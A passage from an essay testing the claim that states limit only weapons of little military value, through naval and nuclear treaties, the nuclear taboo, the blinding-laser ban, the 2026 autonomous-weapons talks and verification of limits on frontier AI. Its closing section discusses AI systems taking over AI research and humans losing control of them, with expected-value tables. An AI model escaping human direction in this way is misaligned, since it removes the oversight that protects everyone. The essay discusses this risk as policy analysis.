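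China has little reason to join the United States and Russia in limiting nuclear warheads. It has more than 600, while they are each believed to have more than 5,000, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi, Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026). An equal limit could substantially reduce the American and Russian arsenals and still be far above what China has, while a freeze on all three would keep China's arsenal permanently smaller. Japan objected to the Washington ratio for a similar reason.

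The three presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. No negotiations on limits were under way the following month, according to *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), an editorial by the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for such limits. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* notes that the United States and Russia still carry out several Cold War agreements meant to prevent accidental war, including advance notice of missile launches. It suggests that all three countries could promise to stay below 700 deployed missiles and bombers, a number that China is unlikely to reach anyway. China might accept such a limit because doing so would require it to give up almost nothing.

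### Why rivals limit weapons they value

Realists can answer that these agreements were mostly limits, not bans. This is true of the Washington treaty, the missile-defence treaty and New START. But this answer saves the strong version only by narrowing it to complete bans. The popular idea that states give up only what is of little use to them still does not fit governments that scrapped battleships or cancelled new ones.

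States accept limits on such weapons more readily than bans because cheating on a ban can bring a much larger advantage. If two rivals have 1,550 warheads each and one secretly keeps 100 more, it has about 6% more than its rival, which would hardly change the outcome of a war. If both had promised to keep none, the same 100 warheads would give the cheating state a nuclear monopoly. A ban on a decisive weapon therefore needs much better inspection than a limit does. Baruch's plan failed largely over who would take the risk while the inspectors were getting started.

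The 1987 treaty is the exception, because it abolished a whole class of deployed missiles. Cheating was less dangerous in this case, since a few hidden medium-range missiles would have added little to the thousands of other nuclear weapons that each side kept. Because both sides kept those weapons, a realist can also say that neither gave up a capability it could not replace. The treaty refutes the strong version if "real military value" means that a weapon is useful and commanders want it, but it does not clearly refute the version that counts only what a weapon adds beyond its possible replacements.

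Realists also say that the agreements preserved relative strength. The ratio of 5:5:3 roughly matched the existing fleets, and *The Purposes of Arms Control* describes it as a calculation of military and industrial advantage by Britain and the United States. But preserving relative strength makes agreement between rivals possible. Under the Washington limits, the United States had 62.5% of the combined American and Japanese tonnage. If both countries had doubled their fleets, its share would have been the same, and both would have been poorer. A race to build more of a weapon can leave both sides no better off even when the weapon is extremely useful to them.

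Rival states care about the size of their forces as well as their share of the total. A larger fleet can protect more trade routes, and a few hundred warheads may deter an attack even if the enemy has thousands. The arithmetic of shares also works best for two countries. The United States now wants to deter Russia and China at the same time, so a limit that balances its forces against Russia's may look too low to American planners once they add China's.

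Finally, many of the agreements ended. The Washington limits lasted about 14 years and New START 15, while the treaties of 1972 and 1987 each lasted about three decades. A realist would expect states to leave agreements that no longer serve them. But while the agreements were in force, they led governments to scrap ships and missiles they would otherwise have kept, and rebuilding took years.

The timing supports the realists' view, though. The 1987 treaty operated mostly during the two decades after the Cold War, when neither side had much use for medium-range missiles in Europe, and it broke down as relations worsened. The best evidence against that view is that the two countries signed the treaty and began destroying missiles while they were still military rivals.

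The great-power version of the claim fits these cases poorly, because the strongest states accepted limits on weapons they still relied on. Through the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, they also persuaded most other countries never to acquire nuclear weapons, while they still needed their own.

### Why nobody has used nuclear weapons since 1945

A government can keep a weapon but refuse to use it. Price and Tannenwald argue that fear of retaliation, the common explanation for nuclear non-use, can't explain the first decade after the Second World War, when the United States had what they call a virtual monopoly on nuclear weapons. It faced crises over Berlin, Korea, Indochina and the islands of Quemoy and Matsu off the Chinese coast, and considered its conventional forces weak, but did not use the bomb. Nina Tannenwald, who is mainly responsible for the nuclear part of their argument,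 thinks a taboo against using nuclear weapons gradually developed in these years.

There was little sign of a taboo on nuclear weapons in August 1945. The attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki continued an air campaign that had already burned most large Japanese cities, and most Americans supported them. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project that built the atomic bomb, wanted to drop as many as were ready. But Truman was reluctant to use a third after learning what the first two had done. He later put nuclear weapons under civilian control, which set them apart from other arms.

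His successor, Eisenhower, tried to remove this distinction. He and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wanted commanders to be able to use small nuclear weapons like any others. In 1953, when they discussed how to end the Korean War, they seem to have worried more about public opposition to nuclear use than about any material obstacle. They did not share the public's objection, but they counted it as a reason against using the weapons. During the Quemoy crisis of 1958, State Department officials gave Dulles estimates of how many civilians a nuclear strike would kill, which may have made him less enthusiastic about one.

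Iraq had no nuclear weapons in the 1991 Gulf War, and a small American nuclear weapon might have been effective against its troops in the desert. An American official reportedly said of the nuclear option, "We just don't do things like that." Tannenwald takes this as a sign that leaders had come to see using nuclear weapons as incompatible with their country's identity.

The evidence from the early years is weaker than the word "monopoly" suggests. The Soviet Union had the bomb from 1949, before the Korean War began. It could not easily have attacked the United States but might have attacked American allies. The Americans also had few bombs in the late 1940s and wanted to keep them for a war with the Soviet Union. Korea offered few large targets, and a nuclear attack that failed to stop the Chinese army would have made the bomb look less frightening. Price and Tannenwald themselves mention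 shortages, doubts about effectiveness, allied opinion and luck among the reasons for restraint.

A further objection is that the United States never faced defeat in a war that threatened its survival, so the nuclear taboo was never severely tested. Price and Tannenwald accept this, but reply that American leaders in the 1950s considered using the bomb when much less was at stake, which would seem shocking today. Part of the change since then was material, because the Soviet Union had acquired weapons that could destroy the United States.

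Better conventional weapons explain part of the later restraint. In the Gulf War, the American-led coalition used fuel-air explosives, which officials compared to a small nuclear blast. Officials also said that conventional forces could do equivalent damage without the moral problems of nuclear weapons. A nuclear weapon adds little value over a good substitute, so a realist can explain its non-use without a taboo. Price and Tannenwald answer that the taboo encouraged the United States to develop the substitutes. Both explanations can be right, since armies also wanted accurate weapons for reasons unrelated to nuclear weapons.

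### What the public would support

If public disapproval restrains leaders, it matters whether the public objects to nuclear weapons themselves or only expects them to be a poor choice. Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested this on Americans in *Atomic Aversion* (2013). Participants read an invented news story in which al-Qaeda was building a nuclear bomb at a remote site in Syria, and the president could attack the site with either conventional or nuclear missiles. In the story, both options were expected to kill the same number of civilians.

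The researchers randomly assigned each participant a story in which the conventional strike had a 90%, 70% or 45% chance of destroying the site. The nuclear strike always had a 90% chance. The experiment thus directly varied the nuclear weapon's value over replacement.

When the two strikes were equally effective, about 19% of participants preferred the nuclear one. When the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed, slightly more than half preferred it. More people said they would approve of a nuclear strike if the president had already ordered it. Those who opposed nuclear use mostly worried that it would set a precedent for other countries to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. Press, Sagan and Valentino concluded that most Americans have only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons and judge them mainly by their military effectiveness.

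The aversion may be stronger than this conclusion suggests. About four in five participants preferred the conventional strike to the nuclear one when both would work equally well, and nearly half preferred it even when it would probably fail to stop a terrorist bomb. That is a large military sacrifice, although people who feared setting a precedent may have been thinking about future security rather than obeying a taboo.

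Most later experiments found similar results. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Sagan and Valentino described a war in which a nuclear attack on an Iranian city would save 20,000 American soldiers. A majority of Americans approved of the attack, even in a version where it killed two million civilians. *Kettles of Hawks* (2022), by Sagan, Valentino and Janina Dill, found considerable support in Britain, France and Israel too when nuclear use offered a military advantage. But Lisa Koch and Matthew Wells reported in *Still Taboo?* (2021) that support fell when people read vivid descriptions of what nuclear weapons do to their victims. A real president would receive such descriptions, as Dulles did in 1958.

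None of these experiments included the people who would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. They suggest that a president who wanted to use one could find more public support than Eisenhower expected, at least if no other weapon would do. They also make it harder to argue that nuclear weapons have gone unused because the whole public believes they are unacceptable no matter how useful they are.

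American planners are again discussing limited uses of nuclear weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026), the Pentagon intends to put more emphasis on tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use in a regional war. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary of defense for policy, said in August 2026 that he wanted to give the president "credible, rational nuclear options". Admiral Richard Correll, who commands American nuclear forces, said the purpose was to deter enemies from using such weapons first, so the change need not make nuclear use more likely. But Colby is a civilian, and Price and Tannenwald argued that top civilian officials and the public did more than the armed forces to uphold the norm against nuclear use.

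## Blinding lasers and autonomous weapons

In 1995, governments banned lasers designed to blind people before any army was known to have used one in battle. Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human operator, often cite this ban as proof that governments can act early. Crootof, the legal scholar who thinks states will not give up uniquely effective weapons, argued in 2015 that the ban is a poor precedent.

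### The laser protocol

A laser can blind because the eye focuses its beam onto a very small spot on the retina, where even a beam too weak to burn skin can permanently destroy tissue. By the 1990s armies were using lasers to measure distances, guide weapons and communicate, so a laser weapon aimed at people's eyes needed little further development.

Sweden and Switzerland proposed a ban on blinding lasers at a Red Cross conference in 1986, but most governments knew nothing about them and took them for science fiction. The Red Cross then held expert meetings, and in 1994 it published a pamphlet comparing lasers with the gas that had blinded soldiers in 1918. Early in 1995, manufacturers advertised two kinds of blinding laser for sale, which made the subject harder to dismiss.

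The United States had its own research programme. After lobbying by Human Rights Watch and other groups, the Pentagon reversed its position in 1995 and cancelled the programme shortly before the next round of talks. Defense Secretary William Perry announced that American forces would not use lasers to blind people. The Pentagon later specified that it meant deliberate blinding, and that any ban should exclude accidental injuries from other lasers.

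The ban took the form of a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that also contains the 1980 rules on landmines. Parties may not use or transfer laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, but they may still make and keep them. The protocol protects people looking with the naked eye or through ordinary glasses, but not a gunner looking through a magnifying sight. The protocol does not forbid blinding someone by accident with a range-finder, or as a side effect of aiming a laser at an enemy's optical equipment, though armies must take feasible precautions. Dazzlers, which briefly overwhelm a person's sight, are also legal, and soldiers use them to stop drivers approaching a checkpoint.

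The ban on blinding lasers let armies keep almost all their existing uses of lasers. A blinding laser works only on someone who is facing it, and smoke, fog or suitable goggles can stop the beam. A rifle disables the same soldier more reliably, and a dazzler can spoil his aim. Governments at the time broadly agreed that blinding lasers would be of limited use in battle.

Some evidence suggests that blinding lasers did have military value. The Pentagon had paid for research on them, and manufacturers expected to find buyers. A cheap laser might also have been valuable against expensive aircraft, since a blinded pilot can't land. But that would have given the United States, which had the world's strongest air force, a reason to want the weapon banned. This fits the great-power version of the claim, although two small countries started the campaign and the United States joined late.

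The laser case doesn't refute the strong version of the claim if "real military value" means the value a weapon adds beyond what the alternatives offer. No army has used blinding lasers since 1995, but this adds little support for the claim because the ban itself may be the reason.

### Does it help to act early?

Watts opens his history of weapons law with a remark by Alfred Mahan, an American delegate at The Hague in 1899, that people have always called new weapons barbarous and armies have adopted them anyway. Blinding lasers are so far an exception, perhaps partly because states banned them before any army had trained with them or built its plans around them. Few officers therefore had a stake in keeping them.

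Campaigners who act early are also at a disadvantage, because a weapon that nobody has used has no victims. When Mahan opposed the ban on gas shells, he argued that nobody could yet prove they were needlessly cruel. Campaigners try to overcome this by comparing the new weapon with one that people already condemn, as the Red Cross did with gas. Opponents of a ban on autonomous weapons accuse campaigners of exaggerating the danger.

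A state may even support a ban on a weapon that does not yet exist because it expects the weapon to be powerful. Britain had not ratified the 1899 ban on bombing from balloons, but it backed the renewal in 1907 because it feared that aircraft might threaten its naval supremacy. The continental powers that refused to renew the ban also expected aircraft to matter in war, but thought they would benefit. The case shows why a state might want to outlaw a powerful weapon, but it does not show that a state can succeed in doing so.

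Defenders of early rules argue that even a failed rule gives later lawmakers something to build on. The unratified bombing rules of 1923 influenced the League of Nations in the 1930s, and in 1963 a Tokyo court treated them as customary law when it judged the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The rules did influence the law, but too late to protect the cities bombed in the Second World War. Defenders also argue that states rarely deregulate a weapon, but five countries have since left the Mine Ban Treaty, which weakens this argument.

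### What an autonomous weapon is

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets "based on sensor processing rather than human input", according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). Governments have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, mostly in a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems. The group's working draft, *Rolling text* (2025), describes a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts if a human specified the type of target in advance, or if it only damages objects.

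Some autonomous weapons are decades old. Warships carry guns that can detect and shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor may not react in time. The Israeli Harpy, a drone from the 1990s, searches an area for enemy radars and dives into one when it detects the signal.

Much of what people call AI warfare falls outside the draft's definition. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) summarises a Guardian report that Israel and the United States have used AI systems to help choose targets for tens of thousands of strikes in Gaza and Iran. If an officer approves the target and a pilot drops the bomb, the weapon is not autonomous, however little time the officer spent on the decision. A drone that follows a target its pilot has chosen probably falls outside the definition too.

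### Crootof's objection

Crootof argues that blinding lasers are a poor precedent because autonomous weapons lack the features that she and Watts think favour a ban. Blinding lasers had good substitutes and formed a narrow category that a treaty could describe in a sentence. Autonomous weapons are already in service, and they can do things that remotely controlled weapons can't, such as reacting faster than a person or continuing an attack after losing contact with the operator. The category also has no obvious boundary, because software can add autonomy to a missile, a drone or a ship's gun. Two drones may differ only in their code, so a state could hide a violation much more easily than it could hide a minefield.

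Supporters of a treaty answer that they want to ban only some autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch wants a protocol that would also regulate the rest. The laser protocol similarly banned one use of a broad and valuable technology. This is a good answer to the objection about definitions, and governments have since agreed on a description of the weapons, though not easily. In 2025 Austria warned that adopting a "low-quality definition" for the sake of consensus would do lasting damage, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*.

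The ban on blinding lasers is a weak answer to the objection that states ban only weapons of little military value. Lawyers could separate blinding lasers from other lasers because armies hardly wanted them. Armies may want the autonomous weapons that campaigners most want to prohibit, which find and attack people without supervision. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, points out that some of the governments ready to negotiate have declared a military interest in autonomous weapons. This suggests that military interest doesn't always lead governments to oppose negotiations, but agreeing to negotiate commits them to very little.

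### How useful are they?

The strongest argument for autonomy in Ukraine is that it counters jamming. Small attack drones usually depend on a radio link, and both armies jam it, so many drones lose contact just before they hit. Software that follows the target over the last stretch solves this problem. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, estimated in 2025 that such guidance raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army needs an average of fewer than two drones per hit instead of about seven.

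These figures are estimates, and they apply to drones whose pilot has already picked the target. They show the value of partial autonomy, which the proposed rules would mostly not restrict. The further gain from letting drones choose their own targets is much less certain. Pilots could handle several drones at once, and drones could search places that no radio signal reaches, but the software would have to distinguish enemy soldiers from civilians and friendly troops.

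RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* reports that Ukrainian operators increasingly assign tasks to a group of drones instead of flying each one by hand. Manufacturers there expect reconnaissance drones to fly without an operator but think that humans will continue to decide on strikes. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports activists' claims that drones have attacked targets independently in a few conflicts, though not on a wide scale. So for now, armies' interest in fully autonomous attack depends more on expectations than on proven results. In 1899 and 1907, similar expectations were enough to keep states from giving up the submarine and the bomber.

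### The talks in Geneva

The convention's 2021 review conference ended without progress after Japan, the United States and others blocked moves towards binding rules, The Japan Times (2021) reported. Support for rules grew in the following years. Stop Killer Robots (2025) counted 156 states supporting a General Assembly resolution that urged the expert group to finish its draft "with a view to future negotiation". By August 2026, more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate based on that draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026).

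The draft of December 2025 would have constrained armies little. Its firm prohibitions covered weapons that the general law of war already forbids, namely those that cause unnecessary suffering, strike indiscriminately or have effects that nobody can anticipate and limit. Watts found that that law's principles are too vague to have restrained weapons much. The draft's more demanding provisions were only recommendations. States "should" limit the area, duration and number of attacks, make sure that someone can switch the weapon off in time, and use it only against "military objects". Read strictly, the last phrase would rule out attacks on soldiers.

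The group adopted its final text by consensus on 4 September 2026. American and Russian delegates had spent about 15 hours amending it and had removed a requirement that a human check targets identified by AI before a strike, RBC-Ukraine reports. That requirement would have made a practical difference to armies. Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute, according to an unofficial transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

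At the same meeting, Russia said that existing law was sufficient and that each state should decide how to keep weapons under human control. It also claimed that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm from war. China supported developing new rules by consensus. In 2018, it had told the group that the category should include only weapons that, among other things, cannot be stopped once started and kill regardless of the target. Hardly any commander would want such a weapon, so a ban based on that definition would require China to give up almost nothing.

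The review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four others asked for a treaty within a year. Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey preferred a non-binding agreement. Ukraine, China and Iran said they supported or would accept a new protocol.

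Decisions need the consent of all 128 parties, and Russia used this to weaken the text line by line. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the final night. Løvold works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, but the wire agencies describe the result similarly. At two in the morning, the draft still said the parties would "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both phrases. By half past three, the parties were to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", with no mention of prohibitions. They are supposed to finish by 2028, and the result may not be binding. Diplomats told the Guardian that the Americans, unlike the Russians, had looked for a compromise, although they too refused to promise a treaty.

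Ukraine's openness to a new protocol seems to be only weak evidence against the tendency version. Ukraine is fighting a larger army and has more to gain from autonomous drones than almost any other country. But it also needs the goodwill of its European allies, and it could expect Russia to block an agreement, so it risked little by supporting one. A better test would be whether Ukraine accepted a specific rule that grounded drones it was using.

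### Human control of nuclear weapons

At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022. The Lima statement, which appeared in the American account of the meeting, has no legal force, does not define control and gives neither side a way to check on the other.

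Neither government is likely to have given anything up, because automatic nuclear launch had low or negative value before anyone promised to forgo it. The main military reason to automate a launch is to guarantee retaliation if an attack kills the country's leaders. The Soviet Union worried about this enough to build a system known as Perimeter in the 1980s, but it still left the final step to a few officers in a bunker. Soviet planners reportedly considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. The United States has submarines that could survive a first strike, so it needs automation even less. An accidental launch would be a catastrophe for both countries, and leaders have little wish to hand their most important decision to a machine.

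The statement also doesn't restrict the uses of AI that nuclear forces might actually want, such as detecting missiles, assessing an attack and recommending a response. A president would still be formally in control even if he had only six minutes to decide and a computer was recommending a response with high confidence.

For these reasons the Lima statement is better evidence of a shared preference than of restraint, but it can still be useful. The signatories of the 1899 gas ban also gave up nothing, yet that ban made the stronger ban of 1922 easier to propose. Keeping to the Lima statement would count as restraint only if faster missiles or better submarine detection made automatic launch more attractive. The statement would then also give each side a known standard for noticing if the other departed from it.

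Bot Mutiny reports that the United States said Donald Trump and Xi discussed human control of autonomous weapons during the week of the Geneva conference. Washington still refused a binding treaty. Both governments seem willing to endorse human control as a principle, as Russia does, so long as each can decide what the principle requires.

### Which rules could pass?

The tendency version predicts that agreement on each of the current proposals will depend on how much military advantage the armies developing these weapons would lose under it.

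| Proposed rule | What armies would lose | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| No weapons that cannot comply with existing law | Nothing they may lawfully use today | Wide agreement |
| Humans decide on nuclear use | Very little | Agreement, at least as a declaration |
| Someone must be able to switch the weapon off | Some attacks beyond radio range | Agreement with exceptions, such as a timer that ends the mission |
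| No autonomous attacks on people | Possibly a great deal in infantry fighting and border defence | A treaty without the main military powers |
| A human approves every target | Defence against fast missiles, and attacks through jamming | Failure |
| No autonomous weapons at all | All of the above, including defences that navies already rely on | Failure |

The expert group had already agreed on the first rule and dropped a version of the fifth, so those two predictions are not forecasts. The prediction about attacks on people is the most informative, because nobody yet knows how well such weapons work. If they perform badly, or if armies find that they kill too many of their own soldiers, a ban would be consistent with even the strong version. The strong version is wrong if the weapons work well and the United States, Russia and China still accept a binding prohibition.

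Cheap autonomous drones could help armed groups and poor states threaten expensive bases and ships, much as torpedo boats once threatened large fleets. On the great-power version, the strongest states might then agree to stop the weapons from spreading while keeping their own. The laser protocol's ban on transfers could serve as a model, but such a rule would be hard to enforce because a small workshop can build a drone and anyone can copy software.

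Supporters of a treaty could also negotiate it outside the convention, as the campaign against landmines did. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch told the Guardian that states can negotiate a treaty in 15 months. They could probably write much stronger rules if they didn't need Russia's consent. If the landmine treaty is a guide, many states with no urgent need for the weapons would join, but some that face a dangerous neighbour would stay out or later leave.

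## What the claim predicts for the most capable AI systems

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A limit on frontier AI would restrict what governments and companies may build, before anyone has settled what it is for, whereas a treaty on autonomous weapons would restrict how armies attack.

Some strategists expect the most capable AI systems to matter more than any single weapon. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predict that a country's economic power will come to depend on how many advanced AI chips it has, because AI can do work that people do now. They think a country with superintelligence, AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could speed up all its later military inventions. These are only expectations, but states may base their decisions on them, as they did with expectations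 about the airship.

### Three predictions

If the strong version of the claim is right, governments will agree only to measures that require no sacrifice. They may hold talks, set up emergency telephone lines and declare that humans should stay in charge, but neither the United States nor China will stop a project that its own officials consider valuable. A single lasting, binding limit that stopped such a project would refute this version.

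The tendency version predicts that limits will be very hard to agree on but not impossible. They should have the best chance where states can check on each other and only a few have to take part. Frontier AI partly meets the second condition, because it needs advanced chips that few companies can make. Scharre and Lamberth describe how the United States used this bottleneck in 2020 to cut off Huawei, a Chinese telecommunications company, from advanced chips made in Taiwan. It did this by restricting the use of American equipment in the factories. But they warn that a country cut off from chips will try harder to build its own industry, and that more efficient methods may let others train AI with less computing power. The number of states that have to agree may therefore grow.

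On the great-power version of the claim, the United States and China will not ban frontier AI while they want it themselves. They may still try to keep it from others, as the nuclear powers did with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend a similar policy, in which governments treat advanced chips like enriched uranium, track their location, and stop smugglers from supplying terrorist groups and small pariah states. The leading countries would give up very little apart from some sales.

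### The civilian value of AI

The Chemical Weapons Convention could ban nerve gas without shutting down the chemical industry, because a fertiliser company doesn't need nerve gas. The civilian and military uses of frontier AI are harder to separate. A system that finds faults in a bank's software can also find them in an enemy's. A government that stopped the training of more capable systems would therefore give up medical research and economic growth along with a possible weapon.

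Civilian benefits can remove the reason for an agreement. In the repeated-encounter example, each of two rivals got −3 when both used a weapon, so both preferred mutual restraint, which gave them 0. Suppose the same technology also gives each owner a civilian benefit of 5. Each rival now gets 2 when both have it, which is more than 0, so neither has a reason to want a ban, however good the inspectors are.

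Something similar may explain why states have never seriously tried to limit electricity or the internal combustion engine as such, although both transformed war. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023), a study of how civilian uses affect arms control, leaves such technologies out of its main data because they are neither weapons nor platforms that carry weapons. Vaynman and Volpe add in their appendix that states would gain little from restraint in these cases, and that competition can leave both sides better off. They put semiconductors and high-performance computers in the same group. Frontier AI will probably follow this pattern unless governments come to believe that building it poses a large shared danger.

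Giving up AI will also become harder as people come to depend on it. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a future economy run by AI to an electricity grid, which nobody can switch off without immense harm. States would give up less by agreeing to a limit early, as they did with blinding lasers, but Scharre and Lamberth warn that hype about AI may make armed forces reluctant to accept one.

### "No AI" and "no gas"

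Soldiers in the Second World War could tell whether the enemy had used gas. Scharre and Lamberth point out that a rule of "no AI" would be much less clear, because people disagree about which software counts as AI. They compare such a rule to a promise by the states of the late 19th century not to industrialise, which would have left it unclear whether an army could move its troops on civilian railways. Many military uses of AI are just as ordinary, such as predicting when an engine will need repair.

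States wrote rules for particular industrial products, including exploding bullets and poison gas, without banning chemistry. Scharre and Lamberth therefore expect agreements on particular military uses of AI to be more practical than a general ban. Such agreements work less well if the danger comes from a system's general abilities rather than from one use of it. For example, a rule against AI-designed weapons would not stop a company from building a system that could design them.

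*Superintelligence Strategy* and several other proposals focus on computing power instead, since training a frontier system takes many chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concedes that a direct ban on dangerous AI is not yet feasible, because people understand the dangers too poorly to define which AI is dangerous. It proposes checking that nobody uses AI chips for large training runs.

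A limit on the size of training runs is precise, but any number is arbitrary, so it lacks the natural stopping point that "no gas" provided. The Washington treaty's limit of 35,000 tons for a battleship was arbitrary too, and it mostly held for 14 years. A computing limit would probably need revision much sooner. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, a developer would need only an eighth as much after three years. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit to prevent the same systems, and each reduction would affect more civilian work.

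### Detecting cheating without exposing secrets

Vaynman and Volpe explain the arms control record by two features of a technology other than its military value. These are how easily an observer can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely armed forces and the economy use it. If the two uses look alike, a treaty needs closer inspection to catch cheating. Each inspection exposes more secrets unrelated to the treaty when the technology is widely used.

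They studied 24 technologies, some of which changed category over time. These are some of their examples.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell military from civilian | Long-range missiles since 1970 | Warships, aircraft, artillery |
| Hard to tell military from civilian | Nuclear technology, chemical weapons | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites since 1970 |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right of this table a "dead zone", where states need intrusive inspections but can't tolerate them. Nuclear technology also requires intrusive inspections, because the same plant can make fuel for a power station or a bomb. But nuclear plants are separate from most other military activity, so inspecting them reveals little about a country's tanks or ships.

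Missiles are their best evidence that military value alone doesn't determine whether states limit a weapon. In 1964 the superpowers tried to agree on a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites as Soviet missiles, so the Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s missiles stood in underground silos and space rockets had become visibly different from them. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits. Missiles had not become less valuable. However, the Soviet arsenal had caught up with the American one, which probably made a freeze more acceptable to Soviet leaders.

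By contrast, the superpowers failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to agree on a ban on anti-satellite weapons, partly because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. The Soviet Union wanted the ban to cover the American space shuttle. But Scharre and Lamberth note that both sides held back from anti-satellite weapons for a time without a treaty. Vaynman and Volpe's theory is about whether states can reach agreements, so it does not cover restraint without one.

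They predict that efforts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges" because military AI looks like civilian AI from the outside, and inspectors who read the code might learn about many other weapons and products. This is a reasonable inference, but their data do not test it directly, since AI is not one of their 24 technologies. Only five of the 24 fall in the dead zone. One of these, biotechnology, led to a treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, but it has no inspectors.

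Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states should regulate what others do with AI instead of what they possess. For example, a navy could follow rules about how its robot ships behave near foreign vessels, and other navies could see whether it complied. They admit that states can respond only after the damage is done. That may be tolerable for a collision at sea, but not if the first failure of an AI system could be catastrophic.

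### Checking computing power

Supporters of limits on computing power hope to avoid the dead zone by inspecting equipment instead of software. Under the scheme in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, inspectors would locate chips, exclude those that could not support a large training run, such as the ones in personal computers, and check how data centres used the rest. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) draws on the work of nuclear inspectors, who verify that a state's declarations are correct and complete. For AI, this would mean checking what happens at the declared sites and looking for undeclared ones.

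Hendrycks and colleagues think satellites can easily find undeclared data centres. This is plausible for the largest sites, which need a lot of electricity and cooling, but less so for many small sites working together. They also propose changing the chips. A chip could estimate which country it is in from the delay of signals sent to several known places. It could also stop working unless its owner regularly renewed a licence, or refuse to connect to chips outside an approved group.

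These features are meant mainly to stop smuggling, and Hendrycks and colleagues do not claim that the features are perfectly secure. They would work less well between great powers, because a country that makes its own chips can leave them out, and neither the United States nor China is likely to let the other have the ability to turn off its computers.

Scharre and Lamberth warn that a state could change the software at a declared site as soon as inspectors left, much faster than it could build a missile. Continuous monitoring might prevent this, but would expose more secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI system could examine the code on site and report only whether the operator was complying. They call this idea speculative, and both governments would have to trust the system doing the inspecting. An agreement also needs enforcement, since detecting a violation achieves little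 if nobody can respond. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) classifies ways of both verifying and enforcing an agreement.

If these methods worked, frontier AI would become more like nuclear technology, with a scarce physical ingredient and a limited number of places to inspect. The comparison is imperfect because a large data centre may be used to train a new system, answer customers' questions and do military work in the same week, so an inspector could learn about all three. Even so, a limit on training seems easier to verify than a ban on military AI. Like the limits on nuclear warheads, it would be less dangerous to rely on than a total ban. But AI inspections would take time to start, and a similar delay was a large part of the trouble with the Baruch Plan.

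### A danger to the owner

The main argument against applying the claim to AI comes from Royse himself. In *Aerial Bombardment*, he wrote that states could ban poison partly because it was "dangerous to the army employing it". American officials had a similar worry about biological weapons in 1969. If people can't control the most advanced AI, it may have low or even negative value to its owners, and a ban would be consistent with the strong version of the claim.

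Hendrycks and colleagues think the danger would be greatest if AI systems took over AI research completely. They imagine 10,000 copies of a system that does research 100 times as fast as a person. Even if progress sped up only tenfold, ten years of development would take one year, and people might no longer understand or direct it. They consider loss of control "highly likely" if anyone starts this process at full speed. Nobody can fully test this judgement in advance, because a realistic test would carry the same danger.

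Suppose that a government values success at 4 and puts the cost of losing control at 100. If *p* is the chance of losing control, the expected value of building the system is

4(1 − *p*) − 100*p* = 4 − 104*p*.

This is zero when *p* is 4/104, or about 3.8%. If *p* is 1%, building is worth 2.96. If *p* is 10%, building is worth −6.4, and a government that cares only about its own interests should not want the system.

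Some people would accept much less risk than 3.8%. Before the first nuclear test, scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, set the highest acceptable chance at three in a million. By the same reasoning as in the example, that threshold is right if the disaster would be about 333,000 times as bad as success would be good.

An army can avoid harm from its own poison by not using it, but a country that doesn't build AI is still at risk from a rival's AI if losing control would harm everyone. The next table gives the expected results for two countries, with A's first. Each country that builds AI has a separate 10% chance of losing control of it, in which case both countries lose 100. If only one country succeeds, it gains 4 and the one left behind loses 30. If both succeed, their advantages cancel out and each gets 0.

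| | B refrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A refrains | 0, 0 | −37, −6.4 |
| A builds | −6.4, −37 | −19, −19 |

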